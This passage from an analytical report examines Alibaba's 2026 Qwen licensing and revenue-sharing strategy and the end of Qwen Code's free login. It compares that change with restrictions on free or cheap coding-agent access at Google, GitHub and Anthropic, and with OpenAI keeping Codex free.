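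Qwen was still very popular, and Hugging Face described it as one of the largest foundations of open AI. But download counts include older models and repeated automated downloads of the same file. They show that developers wanted Qwen's open models, but not whether Alibaba would keep publishing its best ones or whether the downloads brought in any money.

### The plan to ask for a share of revenue

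In early August, Alibaba was preparing to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and planned to ask large commercial users for a share of the revenue they made from the model, according to two unnamed people cited by Reuters. They said Alibaba had not yet settled the rate. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model* reproduces the Reuters report, and TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) dates the news to 7 August.

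Until then, Alibaba had charged for models on its own cloud but let customers run most of its open models elsewhere for free. The new plan followed the example of Moonshot, whose licence for Kimi K3 requires anyone who sells access to the model and makes more than $20 million a year to reach a commercial agreement. One of the sources said Moonshot asked for up to 30% of revenue.

Alibaba released the weights five days later, on 12 August, under a custom licence that put part of the plan into effect. Most users can run the model for free, even commercially. Companies that sell access to it, or sell certain assistants built on it, need a separate licence once they make more than $50 million in any 12 months. Very large users also have to credit the model.

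The published terms do not specify a percentage for revenue sharing, according to eWeek and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba can ask for a share of revenue when it negotiates the separate licence, but no such agreement for Qwen3.8-Max appears to be public. The two accounts also differ on what counts towards the $50 million. In one it seems to be the company's combined revenue, and in the other the revenue of the service that uses the model. This difference determines whether a large company with a small AI product has to negotiate a licence.

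A hosting company that sells only access to Qwen3.8-Max would owe Alibaba nothing on sales of $10 million a year, but would need a separate licence at $60 million. A bank of any size that runs the model only for its own staff would not need that licence. These terms are much looser than MiniMax's for M2.7, which also required permission for internal commercial use.

The licence lets Alibaba ask large hosts for payment without closing the model to everyone else. This addresses the worry of Alibaba's critics of open source that another host could make money from a model Alibaba paid to train. Alibaba also kept some features for its own service. Qwen describes the downloadable model as text-only, while the version it sells on Qwen Cloud accepts images, can answer without a reasoning step and handles a million tokens by default.

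Competition seems to have influenced the decision as well. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days of Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3 weights, after Moonshot and other Chinese companies had led in open models for months. Alibaba responded to Moonshot by publishing a larger model than any it had released before, which it would have had little reason to do if it had simply been retreating from open weights since April.

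### Qwen4-Max and the first open Qwen4 model

Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba kept the weights of its next flagship closed. It released Qwen4-Max on 16 November at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Both prices were a quarter lower than those for Qwen3.8-Max at its August launch. The article's summary contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model whose weights Alibaba had published. After three months, Alibaba had returned to its usual practice of keeping Max weights closed.

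At the launch, Alibaba said it would publish smaller Qwen4 models as open source. It released the first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, 18 days later under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that the model runs in 18 GB of memory and beats Qwen3.8-27B on ten benchmarks. That makes it a realistic choice for a former Qwen Code user with a 24 GB graphics card.

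By December, Alibaba was again publishing small models freely and selling the largest one itself, much as it had in 2024. Its mid-sized models had changed most, going from open in February to closed in April, followed in August by a 125-billion-parameter preview whose licence may not be open source. Alibaba seems to have decided separately whether to open each model, with more attention to revenue than before.

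### How far the strategy explains the end of the free login

Nobody at Alibaba appears to have publicly linked the reorganisation to Qwen Code's free login, and the order of events only partly supports a link.

Qwen halved the free allowance in early February, about a month before Lin resigned and before Wu announced the Token Hub, so the new management cannot have caused the first cut. On 8 April, weeks after Wu announced the Token Hub, Qwen was still advertising 1,000 free calls a day to Qwen3.6-Plus. If Wu's reorganisation led to the closure, either managers made the decision very late or it took some time to reach the people who wrote Qwen Code's weekly updates.

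Alibaba's move towards closed models explains little about why Qwen Code's free tier ended, because a company can offer free access to a closed model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.6-Plus for nearly two weeks.

The pressure to earn money from tokens is a better explanation. Anyone with a qwen.ai account could make hundreds of free requests a day, using the tokens Wu wanted the cloud business to sell. A manager responsible for that revenue would have had good reason to question the free tier.

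The revenue at stake depends on the number of users, which is unknown. At list price, a million people making 100 requests a day would have received inference worth about a sixth of the annual revenue that Wu forecast in May. For 10,000 people, the share would have been less than 0.2%. These figures overstate the revenue at stake, because most users would not have paid full price.

Alibaba's later behaviour also suggests that its managers did not object to free inference itself. Under the same leadership, the company gave away requests and credits through Qoder, with tighter limits and often a closing date. The managers may have wanted promotions that they could control and that led users to a product Alibaba sold, and Qwen Code's open-ended login was poorly suited to those aims.

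The shortage of computing capacity still better explains the timing, but it does not explain why free users were the ones to lose access. Alibaba could have kept some chips for them and made paying customers wait, but that was unlikely for a company trying to increase its token revenue. The new strategy probably made the free login easy to cut once chips were scarce. Figures for how many free users later became paying customers would help to test this, but Alibaba does not appear to have published any.

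## Cuts to cheap AI coding access at Google, GitHub and Anthropic

Google, GitHub and Anthropic also restricted free or cheap coding access, or tested doing so, between December 2025 and June 2026. GitHub and Anthropic acted within a week of the end of Qwen Code's free tier. These cuts weaken the case that Alibaba closed the free login because it was turning away from openness, since companies with no such policy should have had less reason to make similar cuts.

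None of these changes made a model less open. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were already closed, and Google publishes weights only for other, smaller models. Microsoft's GitHub mostly sells access to other companies' models through its coding assistant, Copilot.

### Google's cut to free Gemini requests

In early December 2025, a developer complained on Google's forum that the free API limit for Gemini Flash, a fast and cheap model, had fallen overnight from 250 requests a day to 20. The thread, *Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota*, drew many similar complaints, mostly about the lack of warning.

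A Google employee confirmed the cut in the same thread, but not the figures. Google had reduced free use of some models to leave more computing capacity for Gemini 3 Pro and the image model Nano Banana Pro, which were in high demand. The employee called the free tier "highly unstable and not likely to persist". In another thread, *Gemini - rate limit 20 RPD* (requests per day), Google replied that the free tier was for early testing and was never meant as a long-term basis for building things.

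Some users suspected that Google had offered generous limits to attract developers and charge them later. The employee partly agreed, because the free tier was meant to lead developers to the paid API. But one paying user reported constant rate-limit errors, which suggests that the shortage was real.

It is unclear how long the limit of 20 lasted. In May 2026, Google's *Quotas and pricing* for Gemini CLI still listed 250 Flash requests a day with a free API key. Google may have raised the limit again, or it may have left the page out of date, as Alibaba Cloud did with its help page.

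### The end of the free login in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI, which Qwen forked to make Qwen Code, had a free login separate from the free API key. When Google launched the program in June 2025, it offered anyone with a personal Google account 60 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, called this the industry's largest allowance. VentureBeat reported that Google had deliberately set the limits above typical use.

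Qwen added its free login about six weeks after Google's offer, with the same limit per minute and twice as many requests a day. Alibaba probably had Google's offer in mind. After Qwen cut its allowance in February 2026, it was identical to Google's.

Google still offered 1,000 free requests a day in May 2026, while its AI Pro subscribers got 1,500. Individuals therefore had little reason to subscribe just for the coding agent.

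On 19 May, Google announced that Gemini CLI would stop working for free users on 18 June. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI Into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that individual AI Pro and Ultra subscribers lost access on the same date. Companies with Standard or Enterprise licences and anyone with a paid API key kept access. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that the "Login with Google" option has stopped working.

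Google said that developers now needed several agents working together, and directed them to Antigravity CLI, a new terminal agent built on the same underlying system as its Antigravity desktop application. It did not mention cost. The need for several agents is a good reason to build a new program, but it doesn't explain why individuals had to leave the old one while Google kept supporting it for companies.

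Antigravity also let Google measure use differently. In December 2025, Google moved Antigravity's free users to a weekly limit and told them that usage depended on the "work done" by the agent, so a hard task would use more of the quota than a simple one (Google, 2025). Measuring use this way would have made heavy free use easier to control, but Google has not given that as a reason for closing the Gemini CLI login.

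Agentpedia's *Antigravity Plans, AI Credits & Overages Explained*, a third-party guide that its publisher checked against Google's documentation on 30 October 2026, still lists the free Antigravity plan, with a weekly quota. A Qwen Code user who switched to Gemini CLI's free login in April would have had to switch again two months later, but could have continued without paying.

### GitHub and the cost of agents on a flat-rate plan

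On 20 April 2026, GitHub paused new sign-ups for three individual Copilot plans (Pro, Pro+ and Student). The same day, it tightened usage limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the $10 Pro plan.

GitHub blamed its cuts on long agent sessions, often with several agents working in parallel, which used far more computing than it had designed its plans to support. It was now common for a "handful of requests" to cost GitHub more than the customer paid for the plan.

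Alibaba counted every call Qwen Code made to the model as a request, while one GitHub "premium request" could cover everything an agent did after a single instruction. When GitHub (2026) announced a new billing system on 27 April, it acknowledged that a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount.

The table shows the difference using assumed numbers of model calls and tokens, for a model that GitHub counted at its standard rate. More expensive models used up several premium requests at a time.

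| What the user asks for | Model calls | Input tokens per call | Total input tokens | Requests under Qwen OAuth | GitHub premium requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to a short question | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| A small bug fix | 12 | 20,000 | 240,000 | 12 | 1 |
| Several hours of unattended work | 600 | 50,000 | 30 million | 600 | 1 |

The long session processes 15,000 times as much input as the short question, but GitHub would have counted them equally. Alibaba's method was more accurate because it would have counted the session as 600 requests. It still didn't account for the requests getting longer as the session went on, which explains the remaining factor of 25.

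A flat price works when light users pay for heavy ones and nobody can use an extreme amount. The time people need to read and type limits how much they use a chatbot. But an agent can keep calling the model while its user sleeps, and one user can run several agents at once. A few customers can therefore use more than the light users' payments cover, and a free tier has no payments at all.

Willison (2026) wrote in April that heavy users were using about ten times as many tokens as six months earlier. Copilot was also one of the last coding agents to charge by the request, after its competitor Windsurf abandoned a similar system in March.

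GitHub first limited the number of tokens a customer could use per session and per week. On 1 June, after five weeks' notice, it replaced premium requests with credits that customers spend according to the tokens they use. Plan prices stayed the same, and a $10 Pro subscription now included $10 of credits at the models' list prices. Simple code suggestions in the editor remained part of every plan and used no credits.

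For agent use, the Copilot subscription had become a prepayment with no discount for heavy users. At Qwen3.6-Plus's list price and the request size assumed earlier for Alibaba, $10 would buy about 1,500 model calls a month, or 50 a day. Copilot's models probably cost more, so it would buy fewer calls there.

GitHub gave no notice of the April restrictions, but it let dissatisfied customers cancel and get a refund until 20 May. It also kept its free plan, Copilot Free, open to new users (GitHub, 2026). On 1 June, it added Copilot Max, a plan for heavy users, although at first only existing subscribers could upgrade to it (GitHub, 2026). Sign-ups for the paused plans began to reopen on 17 June, after a 58-day pause (GitHub, *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026).

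### Anthropic's pricing page

The day after GitHub's announcement, Anthropic's pricing page stopped listing Claude Code, its coding agent, under the $20 Pro plan. The cheapest plan that still included it was Max, at $100 a month. *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan* (Zitron, 2026) dates the change to the late afternoon of 21 April.

Anthropic made no official announcement, but Amol Avasare, its head of growth, posted on X that the company was testing the change on about 2% of new individual subscribers and that existing customers would keep their access. Within hours, Anthropic had put Claude Code back in the Pro column.

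According to The Decoder, the journalist Ed Zitron objected that Anthropic had changed its pricing page and support documents for every visitor, which did not fit a test on 2% of new customers. Avasare later called the public changes a mistake. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* that this could mean the test was still running and Anthropic had only stopped showing it to everyone else.

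Anthropic's reasons are less clear than GitHub's. According to The Decoder's headline, a manager hinted that current use of Claude had outgrown the Pro and Max plans, which would be much the same problem as GitHub's. Willison guessed that Anthropic wanted to increase revenue and was willing to test even a bad idea. He noted that the $20 plan still included Claude Cowork, which he considered a version of Claude Code for less technical people. If Anthropic had been worried only about the cost of agents, it would have had reason to take both products out of the plan, although programmers may well use more computing.

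Anthropic's case is the weakest of the American ones, since most customers lost nothing and the free plan had not included Claude Code. But it suggests that Anthropic was considering whether a $20 subscription could still include a coding agent.

### How the cases compare with Qwen Code

| Case | What the company cut | Size of the cut | Notice | Reason given | What remained free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
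| Google, December 2025 | Free API requests to Gemini Flash | 250 to 20 a day, according to users | None | Capacity needed for newer models | A small daily allowance |
| Alibaba, April 2026 | Qwen Code's free login | 1,000 to 100 to 0 a day | At most two days | None in the notices | The program and open weights |
| GitHub, April 2026 | New subscriptions, usage limits and Opus in Pro | Sign-ups paused for 58 days | None | Agents' use of computing | Copilot Free |
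| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Code in the $20 plan, in a test | Cheapest plan would have cost $100 | None | A test on about 2% of new customers | Claude without Claude Code |
| Google, June 2026 | Gemini CLI's free login | 1,000 to 0 a day | 30 days | A move to working with several agents | Antigravity's free plan |

These cases make it less likely that Alibaba's change of strategy was the main reason for closing the login. GitHub had no open-weight models to protect from cheaper hosts, yet it found that agents had made its prices unsustainable. Google said it made the December cut to move computing capacity from free users to products in greater demand, which is even closer to Alibaba's likely reason.

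Alibaba may not have had the same reasons as Google, GitHub and Anthropic. Qwen's notices mentioned neither agents nor capacity, and the companies could have acted in the same week by coincidence. Alibaba also went further than GitHub, which mainly restricted paying customers and kept a free plan.

Google's closure of the Gemini CLI login is the closest match to the end of Qwen Code's free tier. Google and Alibaba both ended free access through an open-source terminal program but offered it through a larger platform, Antigravity at Google and Qoder at Alibaba. Antigravity already had a free plan, and Google released Antigravity's terminal agent on the day it announced the closure. Alibaba's users had to wait until June for Qoder's temporary offer.

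### Free access that survived

OpenAI continued to offer free access to its coding agent, Codex, after the other companies made cuts in April 2026. During the confusion over Anthropic's pricing page, Codex engineering lead Thibault Sottiaux promised to keep Codex in both the free and $20 ChatGPT plans. "We have the compute and efficient models to support it," Sottiaux wrote in a post that Willison quotes.

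Sottiaux had an interest in winning over a rival's angry customers, but OpenAI kept the promise for at least seven months. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* still listed Codex as part of the Free and Go plans. Free users could run it in the terminal after signing in with a ChatGPT account, much as Qwen Code users had done with a qwen.ai account.

The free access had limits. TechRadar's *OpenAI hails 1 million Codex downloads, but warns limits may be coming* had reported earlier in the year that Free and Go users might face tighter limits, and OpenAI reserved Codex Cloud, which runs tasks on OpenAI's computers, for more expensive plans. Still, a company that had enough computing capacity and wanted to attract users could offer a free tier for coding agents.

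On 27 February, Anthropic offered maintainers of popular open-source projects six free months of Claude Max, and OpenAI followed in March with six free months of ChatGPT Pro. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) puts the price of each plan at $200 a month, so each subscription was worth $1,200. Both companies chose who qualified and set an end date, whereas Alibaba had offered Qwen Code's free login to anyone with an account.
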